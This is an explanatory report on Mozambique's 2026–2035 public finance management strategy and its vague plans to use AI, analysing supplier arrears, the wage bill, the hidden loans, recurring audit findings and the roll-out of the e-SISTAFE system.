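# Mozambique's plan to use AI in public finance management

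## What the strategy is and what it says about AI

Mozambique's Public Finance Management Strategy 2026–2035 (*Estratégia de Gestão das Finanças Públicas*, or EGFP) is the government's ten-year plan for changing how the state budgets, spends and accounts for public money. The Council of Ministers, the country's cabinet, approved it at its 19th session on 7 July 2026, according to 360 Mozambique's *Mozambique Approves Medium-Term Fiscal Framework for 2027–29*. That day the cabinet also set limits on state spending for the next three years and authorised a US$50 million payment to secure the country's fuel supply. Its spokesperson put the growth forecast at 0.59%, down from 2.8%.

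The AI plans reached the press three months later, on 8 October, when the Portuguese news agency Lusa reported that the government wants AI to help manage the state's finances. Observador ran the dispatch as *Governo moçambicano quer inteligência artificial a ajudar gestão das finanças do Estado* (2026). Lusa linked the plans to a second document, the Digital Transformation Plan for Public Finances 2026–2030 (the digital plan). On 17 October Whitehead (2026), in *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy*, traced them to the strategy itself and called it "newly approved". The strategy was by then more than three months old, so the phrase doesn't indicate a second decision in October.

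### From budget to audit: an order of school desks

Public finance management means the rules and routines by which a state plans, collects, spends, records and audits public money. One purchase is enough to show most of them. Suppose a district needs 2,000 school desks at 3,000 meticais each, or 6 million meticais in all. (The figures are invented.)

Long before anyone orders a desk, the government projects its revenue, spending and debt three years ahead in the Medium-Term Fiscal Framework (CFMP), which sets a ceiling on total spending. The cabinet approved the framework for 2027 to 2029 on 7 July. Within that ceiling, the government drafts the annual Economic and Social Plan and State Budget (PESOE), and parliament votes on it. Parliament voted on the 2026 budget in December 2025. allAfrica's *Mozambique* reported that 163 deputies of the ruling Frelimo party voted for it and all 55 opposition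 deputies present voted against. If the budget has a line for the desks, the school authorities may spend up to that amount, but they do not have the cash until enough taxes, grants and loans arrive during the year.

Officials then invite bids, choose a supplier and sign a contract. Signing creates a commitment, which binds the state to a future payment. Before anyone signs, a sound system checks that the budget line still has 6 million meticais, then reserves the sum so that nobody can promise it twice. If an official signs without recording the contract, the state still owes the money, but the finance ministry cannot see the debt.

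When the desks arrive, somebody has to count them, compare them with the specification and sign a receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and a finance officer compares it with the contract and the receipt. If the district ordered 2,000 desks and received 1,800, the officer should approve 5.4 million meticais and hold back the rest, whatever the invoice total. The work is dull, but much of the protection of public money depends on it. A computer can compare the three documents instantly, but the comparison won't show whether the person who signed the receipt went to see the delivery.

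The treasury then pays. Mozambique has been moving towards electronic payments straight to the recipient's account. In *Fortalecimento da Gestão das Finanças Públicas em Moçambique* (2025), Esther Palacio, who coordinates technical assistance to Mozambique at the International Monetary Fund, counts this among the recent reforms and describes it as a way to reduce corrupt practices. The payment is logged in e-SISTAFE, the computer system the state uses to execute and record its budget. If the treasury has not paid by the due date, the bill becomes part of the state's arrears. The government owed suppliers an estimated total of 81.3 billion meticais (about US$1.27 billion), according to a report of 8 October in allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026).

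Accountants record the 6 million meticais under the right heading, and the government closes its books for the year. Auditors then pick a sample of payments and trace each one back to check whether the budget provided for it, whether suppliers competed, and whether the goods, such as classroom desks, are in place. If the audit comes two years late, auditors can still identify a culprit, but the government will seldom recover the money.

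Revenue has its own cycle, in which taxpayers file returns, the tax authority assesses and collects what they owe, and inspectors choose whom to examine. The money goes into the treasury's account, which also funds the spending cycle. If the revenue forecast in January is too high, the treasury runs short by about October, and a supplier who has delivered all the desks ordered has to wait for payment.

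### The government's aims and the digital plan

360 Mozambique reported in July that the government wants to modernise the management of public resources and make the system more transparent, efficient and focused on results. The government expects better use of public funds, a stronger fiscal balance (the gap between what the state takes in and what it spends) and better services for citizens. These aims are too broad to measure success against without indicators and dates, which remain unknown.

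Finance minister Carla Louveira described the strategy more concretely at a meeting of business associations, according to a 2 November report in allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026). The report lists several measures under the strategy: a State Procurement Agency, a development bank, new tax regulations, a scheme for paying suppliers, and a plan, still in preparation, for refunding value added tax to companies. It gives the strategy's priorities as digital transformation, climate and human capital, "among other priorities", and does not mention AI. This omission is weak evidence about the strategy's text, since a minister speaking to businesspeople who are waiting for their money has reason to talk about payments first. But it does suggest that AI is secondary to the reform, because a procurement agency and a payment schedule need staff, legal powers and cash, and could work without AI.

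Palacio's December 2025 presentation similarly describes the strategy's focus as improving the basic functions of public finance management, including the ability to forecast the economy and the budget together. It pairs the strategy with a digital transformation plan labelled PDTI (information technology development plan). Under that heading, Palacio lists systems that can exchange data, the use of data for strategic decisions, stronger cybersecurity, and better maintenance of the state's existing systems. AI is not listed there either. The PDTI may be an early form of the digital plan that Lusa named ten months later, since both cover the same subject and are paired with the strategy, but this is unconfirmed.

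According to Lusa, the digital plan should make public financial processes more automated, transparent and integrated. In the case of the desks, automation could mean that the payment system automatically rejects an invoice larger than the contract. Integration could mean that the procurement office, the treasury and the tax authority all use the same identification number for the supplier, so that officials could spot unpaid taxes or a false address before the firm wins the bid. For transparency, the government could publish the contract and the payment where a parent or a journalist can find them. The digital plan covers the first half of the ten-year strategy, and digital transformation is one of the strategy's priorities, so the plan is probably how the government intends to carry out that part.

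Mozambique has other digital plans that are easily confused with this one. allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026), published on 23 September, describes a three-year plan for public services in general, due for completion by 2029, with a Citizen Portal as a main component. Inocêncio Impissa, the minister of state administration, is in charge of that plan, and he is also the cabinet spokesperson who announced the July decisions. The two plans may well overlap in practice, because Adilson Gomes, the head of the state's digital agency, wants all public institutions to adopt one technical framework, and the finance systems would presumably have to fit it. The government has also drafted a national AI strategy, which was open for public consultation from 4 May to 4 June 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *Mozambique unveils national AI strategy*.

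### The uses of AI announced so far

The most specific announcement is in a fiscal framework that the cabinet approved on 24 June 2025, a full year before the strategy. In July, Lusa's *Mozambique* (2025) reported that the government planned to introduce AI tools to support the tax authority, as one of several measures to raise revenue by 2028. The others included simpler tax exemptions and an effort to bring informal businesses into the tax net.

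| Announced use | Document | Responsible body | Budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools to support the tax authority (Lusa) | Fiscal framework approved 24 June 2025, with measures for 2026–28 | Tax authority, as user | Unknown | More revenue by 2028; share expected from AI unknown |
| AI to help manage the state's finances (Observador) | Digital plan 2026–2030, reported 8 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | More automated, transparent and integrated processes; no known figure |
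| AI in public finance management (Whitehead) | The strategy, approved 7 July 2026, reported 17 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two October entries may well describe the same intention. Neither specifies whether the government wants software to check the payroll, flag unusual invoices, forecast cash or answer taxpayers' questions. CEDSIF, the state centre that develops Mozambique's public finance information systems, is the obvious candidate to build or buy such tools, but its role in the AI plans is unconfirmed. It is also unknown whether the fiscal framework for 2027–29 keeps the tax tools promised in the previous one.

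These gaps make the plan harder to judge. A ministry could fulfil a general promise to use AI with a chatbot on the tax authority's website or with a system that can stop a hospital's payments. These differ greatly in cost and in the harm an error could do.

### What cabinet approval commits the state to

A government normally uses a strategy of this kind to instruct its own ministries to carry out reforms the cabinet has agreed on. A finance minister can cite it when another department delays, and foreign donors can fit their own programmes around it. Approval does not by itself provide money or change a law, and suppliers and taxpayers cannot enforce the strategy in court.

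Officials cannot act on most of the ten-year strategy until further decisions are made, the largest of them by parliament. By contrast, they could act the next day on a fuel resolution that the cabinet also approved on 7 July. It authorised a payment of US$50 million from a finance ministry account at the Bank of Mozambique, with the requesting body supplying the funds in advance.

Parliament passed the 2026 budget about seven months before the cabinet approved the strategy, so the 2027 budget is the first ordinary one that could include new money for it. To change a budget mid-year, the government must return to parliament. It did so on 24 October 2026, asking for an extra 3.6 billion meticais (about US$56.5 million) of public investment, mostly to repair flood damage, according to a report in allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026). It took this proposal to parliament even though the money was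 already available in an unspent balance of natural gas revenue. Software for the finance ministry will have to compete for funds through the same procedure, in a year when floods and slow growth are strong reasons to spend any leftover money elsewhere.

The other route is foreign funding. EWS's *Mozambique Program to Strengthen Public Expenditure Results (WB-P514896)* (2026), an entry in a database of development bank projects, describes a five-year World Bank programme to support the strategy and wider public sector reform. A grant would cover US$150 million of the US$217 million cost. Two of the programme's three parts deal with staff and the wage bill, and the third with public finance management. The entry, updated in August 2026, listed the programme as proposed, with a board vote due on 28 October. Conditions on a grant of that size could put more pressure on a ministry than its own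 cabinet's resolution does, but they would also shift the work towards the lender's priorities, which here are mainly payroll and pay policy.

Mozambique issued a comparable strategy, on climate finance, as a numbered cabinet resolution. VdA's *Mozambique — National Climate Finance Strategy 2025–2034 (Resolution No. 37/2025)* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that it requires an independent review in the fifth year and a final one in 2034. A similar clause in the EGFP would require the government to review its results around 2030, when the digital plan ends. The text of the EGFP was not at hand for this report, so it is unknown whether it has such a clause or what its resolution number is.

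Even by Palacio's favourable account, Mozambique took most of a decade and a good deal of outside help to turn the fiscal risk pillar of a strategy into a working institution. Fiscal risks are liabilities, such as the debts of state companies, that the budget may have to cover. An assessment in 2013–14 recommended better control of these risks, and the first national public finance strategy then made them one of its pillars. A specialised unit and a first published statement of the risks followed, and later a national directorate and a law on state companies. Denmark, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland supported projects during the reform, at least two of which had a resident adviser. Palacio presents the reform as a success, but the IMF is judging work in which it took part. An AI system would need the same kind of follow-through, and the digital plan allows five years.

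### Three kinds of software that go by the name of AI

In government plans, "AI" may cover rule-based automation, statistical prediction or large language models. These technologies need different data and fail in different ways.

In rule-based automation, which many engineers would not call AI, a person writes a condition and the computer applies it to every record. For the desks, one rule might reject any invoice above the contract price, and another might block a second payment on the same invoice number. The same invoice always gets the same result, and an official can explain that result to a supplier in one sentence. But a rule catches only what its author foresaw. A supplier who bills twice for the same desks, as invoice 117 and then as 117-A, gets past a rule that looks for identical numbers.

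Statistical prediction starts from past records. Suppose that earlier orders for desks had an average price of 3,000 meticais with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 300. A new contract at 4,500 meticais a desk then lies

(4,500 − 3,000) ÷ 300 = 5

standard deviations above the average, and a program that flags everything beyond 3 would send it to a person for review. This is anomaly detection, in its simplest form; real systems weigh many features of a payment together. The flag does not prove fraud. The desks may be of a sturdier type, or the school may lie at the end of a road that is under water for part of the year, and then the flag is a false positive, a proper record that the software marks as suspect. The reverse error is harder to see. If most suppliers have overcharged for years, the average itself is inflated, and a padded invoice looks perfectly normal.

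Other predictive programs learn from cases whose outcome is known. For example, a program given several thousand past tax audits can estimate how likely a new return is to contain an error. Programs that forecast revenue and cash also learn from past results. All these programs depend on long, fairly accurate records and on the future resembling the past, which is a strong assumption in a year when the growth forecast has dropped by more than two percentage points.

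A large language model is an AI model trained on text that can read, summarise and write documents. It can handle material that the other two methods cannot, such as a scanned contract in Portuguese, a delivery note with a remark in the margin, or a supplier's letter disputing a deduction. It could extract the number of desks and the delivery date from the contract, compare them with the receipt and draft a query to the district. With access to other software, it could also send the query or enter the payment, and the ministry would then have to decide how much it may do without a human signature. Such models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and may answer the same question differently on different days. If an auditor wants to know why the state withheld 600,000 meticais, a plausible explanation from the model is not enough.

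A system can combine all three, with a language model turning paper into data, a statistical program ranking payments by risk, and fixed rules determining which payments must wait for an official. It is unknown which of these the Mozambican government intends to use. The aims of the digital plan seem closest to fixed rules, since automated and integrated processes first need good rules and databases that can exchange records. The tax tools announced in 2025 could be predictive programs for choosing whom to audit, or language models that help inspectors with paperwork.

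## The failures in public spending that the reform has to fix

Whether any of this software would help depends on what causes the failures in public spending today. The most visible failure is the 81.3 billion meticais owed to suppliers. The problems with the wage bill, the loans that officials hid from parliament in 2013 and 2014, and the audit findings that recur each year have other causes, some of which software can address much more easily than others.

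### What makes up the supplier debt

Finance minister Carla Louveira broke down the debt in October 2026, at the close of a ministry meeting in Beira. According to allAfrica, the state has recorded 38.9 billion meticais as unpaid spending. A further 33 billion is a potential liability, made up of claims the state has not confirmed but may have to honour. These two amounts total 71.9 billion, leaving 9.4 billion of the debt unexplained.

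The missing part is probably very old debt. *Chapo mais do que duplica para meia centena de biliões de Meticais*, an @Verdade article of 30 November 2026, breaks down the unpaid bills by year, using figures from the finance ministry's repayment strategy.

| Year of purchase | Unpaid bills (billion meticais, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2017 | 9.3 |
| 2018–2022 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 6.2 |
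| 2025 | 29.2 |
| All years | 48.2 |

The bills from 2018 to 2025 come to 38.9 billion, the same as the minister's recorded figure. With the older bills and the potential liability, the sum is

38.9 + 9.3 + 33 = 81.2 billion meticais,

which is within rounding of the announced total. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no official has confirmed it.

Three-fifths of the dated debt comes from 2025 alone. Earlier official figures made that year look much better. In May 2026, according to 360 Mozambique's *Government Prepares New Strategy to Repay 81.3 Billion Meticais Owed to Suppliers* (2026), Louveira told parliament that the state had cut its unpaid bills from €417.5 million to €171.3 million during 2025. In meticais, the government had identified about 31 billion of debt and paid about 18 billion, leaving 12.8 billion. That calculation starts from the debt at the end of 2024 and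 subtracts payments, so it seems to leave out everything the state failed to pay for during 2025. If so, Louveira told parliament that the debt had shrunk in a year when it grew. This explanation still doesn't reconcile the figures, because adding the 29.2 billion from 2025 to the 12.8 billion gives 42 billion, which matches neither 38.9 billion nor 48.2 billion.

Besides its debts to suppliers, the state owes teachers for overtime, second classes, salaries and promotions, and the education and finance ministries are working out how much, according to the Portal do Governo de Moçambique's *MEC e Tesouro procuram desbloquear livro escolar e regularizar dívidas com professores*.

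### How a bill goes unpaid

Arrears can build up even when every official keeps to the budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry signs contracts for 100 million meticais each year, exactly what its budget allows, but the treasury can give it only 90 million. At the end of the first year it owes 10 million. In the second year it pays that bill first, which leaves 80 million for 100 million of new contracts, so it ends the year owing 20 million. After five years of the same 10 million shortfall, it owes 50 million.

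A better cash forecast would let the treasury lower the limit on new contracts before officials sign them. Palacio's presentation for the IMF (2025) lists cash projections, a financial programming committee and the real-time use of e-SISTAFE among Mozambique's recent reforms. Predictive software might make the projections more accurate, but somebody would still have to tell a minister in March that the money for an approved project will not arrive, which is harder than improving the forecast.

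Other arrears begin with purchases made outside e-SISTAFE. Suppose the district in the school desk example has no budget line for the desks. An official orders them by letter and the supplier delivers them, but the finance officer cannot enter the invoice in e-SISTAFE without a budget line. The treasury learns of the 6 million meticais debt only when the supplier's complaints reach it or the ministry sends out a questionnaire.

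Louveira acknowledged purchases of this kind in late 2025. 360 Mozambique's *2024 Debt to Suppliers Estimated at Over $200 Million* (2025) reports that the government plans to collect details of debts from 2018 to 2025 by circular and have the General Inspectorate of Finance, the state's internal auditor, validate them. A fixed rule in e-SISTAFE can block a contract that has no budget cover, but it cannot stop an official from signing one on paper. To prevent this, the law would have to make contracts invalid without a number from the system, and suppliers would have to know that. Software could also help find such debts early. If the tax authority compared the sales to public bodies that companies declare for value added tax with the purchases in e-SISTAFE, an order for desks that appeared only in the tax declarations would stand out within months.

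Unpaid bills can also make the budget deficit look smaller than it is. The IMF's regular review of the economy, *Republic of Mozambique 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), estimates that the deficit narrowed from 6.2% of GDP in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, largely because the state spent less on goods, services and capital projects. In 2025 the state also left 29.2 billion meticais of new bills unpaid and paid off about 18 billion of old ones. If the deficit counts spending only when the treasury pays, it omits the difference of roughly 11 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. A reform meant to reduce the deficit could therefore seem to succeed because suppliers are waiting longer to be paid.

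### The plan to repay suppliers

The cabinet's repayment strategy begins with validating all old debt within 90 days. If the period began with the October announcement, it ends in early January 2027. @Verdade's figures cover 45,617 suppliers, so inspectors starting from nothing would have to validate the claims of about 500 suppliers a day, many of them with several invoices. Software can find duplicate invoices and wrong totals at that speed, but it cannot establish whether a clinic received a delivery of mattresses in 2019. Perhaps nobody can verify the oldest claims.

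After validating the debts, the state plans to pay small suppliers about 6 billion meticais (US$94 million) a year, with priority for health and defence. The Confederation of Economic Associations, the main business lobby, had asked for US$50 million a year and for permission to set unpaid invoices against taxes. @Verdade reports that 27.5 billion meticais will be paid in instalments until 2031, which is consistent with the yearly figure. The other 20.7 billion is owed to 68 suppliers, who will receive five-year treasury bonds. They are owed 43% of the debt, an average of about 305 million meticais each, compared with roughly 600,000 for each of the others.

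The bonds pay interest linked to inflation in Maputo plus a margin. Whether the instalments carry interest is unknown. The government forecasts inflation of 7% in 2027, 6.5% in 2028 and 5.5% in 2029, so a payment made at the end of 2029 without interest would buy about 17% less than the same amount at the end of 2026. A small firm waiting for cash might therefore lose more than a large firm that accepts a bond.

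The central bank warned that delays in paying public debt persist and are reducing market demand for government securities, according to Executive Digest's *Banco de Moçambique diz que "persistem atrasos" no pagamento da dívida pública* (1 October 2026). The IMF found that the delays had spread to short-term securities a year earlier. A construction company that holds a government bond and needs to pay wages this month would have to sell the bond, probably well below face value.

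Accounts of the plan have changed since October. In November Louveira told parliament that the state owed US$1.29 billion and would pay over five years, partly in bonds (The Rio Times, *Mozambique Owes Suppliers US$1.29 Billion*, 2026). Oeil d'Afrique's *Budget 2027 du Mozambique* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that the 2027 budget provides 13.6 billion meticais for 22,232 suppliers, and securities for seven others. The 13.6 billion is more than twice the announced yearly amount, and the number of suppliers receiving securities is far below the earlier figure of 68. The budget may cover only the first group of creditors, or the government may have decided to pay faster.

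To prevent new arrears, the strategy includes a procedural manual, a risk map, and penalties for officials who create debts. The government also wants to amend the decree on delegated powers so that no unit can contract spending outside its budget. It plans to move all tenders from paper to a central digital system, and the new procurement agency should make its first purchases in early 2027. These measures address the cause of the unrecorded debt more directly than any AI plan the government has announced.

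### The wage bill and its target

Wages and debt service take 86% of the revenue the state collects each month, Louveira said in Beira. Unless the state borrows, the remaining 14% has to cover everything else, including medicines, road repairs and school desks. When revenue falls, the state can delay payments to suppliers more easily than teachers' salaries or bank loan repayments, so a high wage bill is a cause of arrears.

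Under the fiscal framework for 2027–29, the state wage bill is to fall to 12% of GDP in 2027, 11.5% in 2028 and 10.7% in 2029. RTP's *Moçambique prevê cortar massa salarial do Estado para 10,7% do PIB* (2026) lists measures including limits on hiring, more audits and proof-of-life checks, faster retirement and halving the percentage paid as seniority bonuses.

The target is a ratio, however, and the government forecasts that the economy will grow by 9.5% in 2029, mostly thanks to gas. If prices across the economy rise by 5.5% as well, GDP in meticais grows by 15.5% that year. The wage bill could then rise by

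(10.7 ÷ 11.5) × 1.155 = 1.075, or 7.5%,

and still meet the target. Now suppose the gas comes late and the economy grows by 3.7%, the forecast for everything except gas. The same payroll would be 11.3% of GDP. The IMF expects the large gas projects to start production from 2030 onward, so such a delay is quite plausible. The government could miss its target while doing everything it promised on pay, or come close to it by luck.

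Software can compare the payroll with other records and help to remove employees who do not exist. In September 2025 the government admitted that there were nearly 19,000 of them. Software can do little about pay scales or the number of nurses, which are political choices. *Mozambique Governance and Public Finance Systems* (Orre, 2025) links the government's refusal to cut the wage bill to the ruling party's reliance on public employees for support. An IMF lending programme lapsed in April 2025 with two reviews still pending, after the IMF and the government failed to agree on such measures.

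### The hidden loans of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 and 2014, three state-controlled companies borrowed about US$2 billion from foreign lenders, officially for tuna fishing and maritime security. Without asking parliament, the finance minister signed guarantees that the state would repay the loans if the companies did not. The tuna company's loan was publicly known, but most of the other borrowing came to light only in 2016. According to the IMF, growth weakened, poverty rose and external financing declined after the scandal, although cyclones and the insurgency in the north have also done much damage since then.

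Mozambique is still paying for the bonds of Ematum, the tuna company. The government renamed the bonds, which made up 9.2% of the country's foreign debt according to a March 2026 allAfrica report. It kept paying the interest even after the Constitutional Council, the country's highest body in matters of constitutional law, declared the whole Ematum scheme illegal.

A better computer system would probably have changed little. e-SISTAFE had been running since 2004, but a guarantee takes no money from a budget line on the day a minister signs it, so a check on payments finds nothing wrong. Anomaly detection software also cannot flag a contract that is missing from its records, and the person with the most authority over those records had a reason to leave them incomplete.

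A public register of guarantees might have helped if the law had treated any guarantee missing from it as void, because lenders would then have had a strong reason to check. The register could be a simple web page, since its effect would come mainly from the legal rule. The directorate for fiscal risks and the tighter laws on guarantees and state companies are at least the right kind of remedy.

Debt figures are still difficult to compare. The fiscal framework puts public debt at 72.1% of GDP in 2026, while the IMF estimates public sector debt at 91.4% for 2025. The IMF's figure probably covers more institutions, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large enough to hide an undisclosed loan.

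### Audit findings that return every year

The Tribunal Administrativo, the court that audits the state, publishes an opinion on the government's accounts each year, with recommendations. The Centre for Public Integrity (CIP), an anti-corruption organisation in Maputo, read the five opinions for 2020 to 2024 to see whether the recommendations had been implemented. CIP's *Análise crítica do grau de implementação das recomendações do Tribunal Administrativo* (2025) sorts the recommendations into ten areas and follows each through later years. CIP counted a recommendation as implemented if the problem disappeared from later opinions, and as ignored if the problem reappeared without visible progress. A separate category covers subjects that the court stopped mentioning without evidence that the problem had been fixed.

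About 90% of the structural recommendations from 2020 to 2022 came up again in 2023 and 2024. The study's annex lists only some of them, so readers cannot reproduce the count. CIP also counts a partly solved problem as recurring if the court mentions it again, even though it has a category for partial progress. The individual cases are serious regardless of the percentage. In 2024 the government carried out more than 100 investment projects that were not in the national portfolio and left about 1.3 billion meticais of short-term borrowing out of the accounts. It used investment money to pay salaries. Agencies also used the 2024 budget to pay bills from earlier years that they had not planned for, which leaves less money for new spending.

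In their next opinion, on the accounts for 2025, the auditors found balances in e-SISTAFE that differed from the money in the bank, according to Jornal Económico's *Tribunal Administrativo moçambicano identifica atrasos no pagamento da dívida em 2025* (2026). They also found that state bodies were still spending outside the single treasury account, through which all public money is supposed to pass. Software could catch the mismatched balances every night by comparing the two sets of figures, which doesn't need AI. Stopping the spending outside the treasury account requires an order to close the other accounts and a penalty for anyone who keeps one open.

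CIP blames the repetition on four things. Nobody publishes a list showing what happened to each recommendation, parliament does not systematically question ministers about them, and prosecutors seldom follow up the cases that auditors report. The government is also short of cash, so it keeps postponing the many remedies that need better information systems and trained staff. Because CIP sees a need for better information systems, it is harder to cite as a critic of technology.

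### Whether technology can cure a political failure

President Daniel Chapo believes digitalising public administration will cut corruption, according to a Club of Mozambique headline (2025). This is plausible because many corrupt payments depend on an official's freedom to choose who gets a contract or whose invoice gets paid first. A system with fixed rules and a permanent record takes away some of that freedom and leaves evidence for auditors and journalists.

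Orre accepts part of the argument. The study, which the Norwegian aid agency Norad commissioned from the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Bergen, is a desk-based assessment of revenue, public finance management, statistics and anti-corruption work. Orre thinks digitalisation can make administration more efficient and reduce officials' discretion, but that it cannot replace sound management and political will. Public finance management gets a D, the lowest grade, even though the finance ministry, the central bank and the audit court have capable people. Orre explains the poor result by the ruling party's interest in letting money leak, and considers political interference a matter of design. That is a strong claim about motives, and the grades are expert judgements. (They are also not quite consistent, with a C for revenue and statistics in the summary table and a D for all four areas in the text.)

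CIP's *Governance in 2026* (Fael, Cortez and colleagues, 2026) finds that digitalisation has advanced while weak enforcement has left corruption uncontrolled. It cites a four-point fall in Mozambique's score on Transparency International's corruption index. The index measures perceptions and covers a year that began in political unrest, so the fall is weak evidence of the effect of any computer system. The report's warning about central procurement deserves more weight. A single digital purchasing system can improve control, but without independent audits it also concentrates decisions in fewer hands.

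Yet in its study of audit recommendations, CIP asks for full integration of e-SISTAFE, which it expects to correct many inconsistencies automatically. When auditors objected to the 100 unregistered projects, the government blamed a mismatch between two e-SISTAFE modules. CIP replied that the law requires registration whether or not the modules are compatible. Its call for integration is consistent with this, because connecting the modules would remove the government's excuse, and anyone who still left out a project would have to do so openly. But integration is still unfinished after more than twenty years, and that delay needs a political explanation.

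The hidden loans count heavily against Chapo's view, since senior officials took the decisive steps outside the system. The evidence from the arrears is more mixed. A good system can prevent unbudgeted orders by district offices, because a junior official cannot change the rules of e-SISTAFE or easily persuade a supplier to ignore them. But the state had recorded 38.9 billion meticais of the unpaid bills, nearly half the total. If officials entered those bills in e-SISTAFE when they fell due, the state had the information it needed but lacked the cash or the will to pay.

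The 68 largest creditors are a further difficulty, because contracts that leave the state owing one company hundreds of millions of meticais presumably need approval at a senior level, where people can obtain exceptions. Digital controls would therefore probably work better on the many small debts than on the few large ones. The dispute is about who can override the system and whether anyone outside the ministry finds out.

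AI anomaly detection produces more findings, but CIP's main complaint is that the government ignores the ones it already has. The one good argument for more detection is that audit coverage is poor. The audit court planned 100 audits in 2024 and completed 52, all of them in the south of the country. A program that ranks transactions in the centre and north by risk could show a small audit team where to go first, but this would be of little use if the government ignored the resulting report too.

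### Baseline measures

The strategy needs starting values that a later government cannot easily reinterpret. The following measures use the figures available at the end of 2026.

| Failure | Starting value | What software could change | Measure of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills unpaid for lack of cash | 29.2 billion meticais from purchases in 2025 | Cash forecasts and limits on new contracts | New unpaid bills per year, by date of purchase |
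| Purchases outside the system | Potential liability of 33 billion meticais | Refusal of contracts without budget cover; comparison with tax records | Value of later contracts that turn up without an entry in e-SISTAFE |
| High wage bill | 12% of GDP planned for 2027 | Removal of false names, but not pay policy | 10.7% by 2029, reported with the share of revenue and of GDP without gas |
| Concealed loans and guarantees | About US$2 billion in 2013–14 | A public register, if the law gives it force | Value of debts discovered after the annual debt report |
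| Ignored audit findings | About 90% of structural recommendations recur | Automatic reconciliation; tracking of each recommendation | Share closed after auditors have checked the remedy |

The supplier debt is the easiest of these to misread. When the government issues bonds to the 68 large creditors, recorded arrears will drop by 20.7 billion meticais without the treasury paying any cash, so the bonds should stay in the count until the state redeems them. Rejected claims should also be reported separately, because rejecting a valid claim lowers the total just as rejecting an invalid one does. If districts start entering every order in e-SISTAFE, known arrears may well rise in the first year, and a finance minister who expects to be judged on the total will have a reason to slow the work down.

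## Preparing the data, systems and staff

An AI tool for Mozambique's public accounts would work mainly from the records in e-SISTAFE. These are far better than what the state had in 2000, but they still omit some purchases. Officials have also entered many payments in a way that hides when the state ordered and received the goods, and software cannot reconstruct those dates.

### From paper ledgers to e-SISTAFE

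Until the early 2000s the state kept its accounts under regulations of 1881 and 1901, inherited from Portuguese rule. *Reformas de Gestão das Finanças Públicas*, by Gulé Júnior, Bata and colleagues, describes how clerks recorded each transaction by hand after the event, without the second, balancing entry that would expose a mistake. More than a third of public resources did not appear in the accounts. Money sat idle in ministries' bank accounts while purchases awaited approval. The chapter gives a contact address at CEDSIF, so it is an insider's account, but it is fairly frank about the slow pace of reform.

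Law 9/2002 created Mozambique's state financial administration system, SISTAFE. The government began making payments through the system's computer platform, e-SISTAFE, in 2004 and merged several bank accounts into a single treasury account that year, according to the IMF (2015), which covers the project only up to 2007. A revised law followed in December 2020 and new regulations in May 2021.

Club of Mozambique reported that e-SISTAFE had 11 modules by its 20th anniversary in late 2024, and that all but the internal audit module were working. The main modules cover planning and budgeting, budget execution, public investment, state assets, payroll and management reports. Taxes, customs and personnel have separate systems, and the personnel system is linked to e-SISTAFE. At the anniversary event, Amílcar Tivane, then deputy finance minister, named public procurement and public debt among the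 functions still to be developed. He also wanted to bring AI into the system's infrastructure, so the ministry had the idea well over a year before the cabinet approved the strategy.

### How a payment passes through the system

For the school desks, e-SISTAFE should reserve the budget before anyone signs the contract, which should show the reservation number so that the supplier can see that the money is set aside. After an official certifies the invoice, the finance officer records that the state owes the money, a step called liquidation, and the treasury pays from the single account.

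However, an IMF team that visited ministries and a district in March 2011 found officials entering the reservation, the liquidation and the payment on the same day. The IMF published the team's report, *Follow-up of the Public Financial Management Reforms* (Pessoa, Azevedo and Feijó, 2023), 12 years after it was written. In virtually all the purchases the team examined, the state had paid before delivery. Suppliers did not trust the state to pay afterwards, and the treasury released budget only one month at a time, so officials had little reason to record a contract early.

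Entering contracts late makes the data unreliable for later use. If an official signs a contract in March but enters it in June, cash forecasts will omit it until June. A program that looks for suspiciously fast payments would also raise false alarms throughout the data, because late entry makes the time between contract and payment look shorter than it was.

The team also found a weakness in the control on paperwork. If an internal control officer recorded that a document was missing, e-SISTAFE blocked the payment. The officers worked under the managers who wanted the payment made, and they recorded no missing documents. Yet auditors had found 530 million meticais of spending without adequate documents in the 2009 accounts. Internal auditors later attributed most of this to poor training and reduced the figure to about 70 million. A predictive program trained on the officers' records would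 learn that the paperwork was always in order. Pessoa and colleagues proposed replacing the automatic block with a checklist covering whether there was an invoice, whether the amount matched and whether there was proof of delivery. Honest answers would help auditors and give a program real examples of bad payments.

Strict rules can also tempt officials to enter false information. *TA-GTAF III*, a document from the Belgian aid agency Enabel about one of its courses, gives the example of a supplier to Pandza Primary School who fails to issue an invoice. The district administration cannot close the expenditure or request April's money, so every payment in the district stops, including those for the rural hospital. An official in that position might well invent the invoice so that payments can resume.

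These practices have probably become less common since 2011 with the recent move to real-time use of e-SISTAFE, but a 2024 IMF summary still found that commitment controls and cash planning could improve. CEDSIF could measure the problem cheaply by calculating the share of transactions with the same date for reservation, liquidation and payment. If that share is still high, the ministry should correct these practices before it pays for a forecasting model.

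### Bodies and transactions outside the system

In 2011, state companies, municipalities, the social security institute and the central bank were outside the budget and the single treasury account. Some municipalities have since received their own version of e-SISTAFE, and the ministry was extending the main system to embassies in 2024. The defence and police sectors had resisted joining the single account as of early 2014, and many donors kept project money in separate accounts.

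Cash advances leave a less obvious gap in the data. An office without access to e-SISTAFE receives money in advance, and the system records the whole sum as spent before the receipts come in. An advance of 5 million meticais to a rural office may therefore appear as one transaction, even though the office paid a dozen suppliers for fuel, exercise books and a new roof. Software that checks e-SISTAFE would have no record of the individual purchases.

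### How long the roll-out took

The spread of e-SISTAFE is the best available evidence of how fast the new plan can move. *Refocusing the Public Financial Management Strategy* (Van Eden, Allen and colleagues, 2023), an IMF report written in 2014, gives figures for the main years of its expansion.

| | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices using e-SISTAFE to prepare and execute budgets | 12 | 438 | 677 |
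| Active users | 4,463 | 6,478 | 18,606 |
| Share of spending paid directly from the single account | 11.5% | 37.6% | 58.6% |
| Share of wages paid directly | 2.7% | 8.6% | 38.5% |

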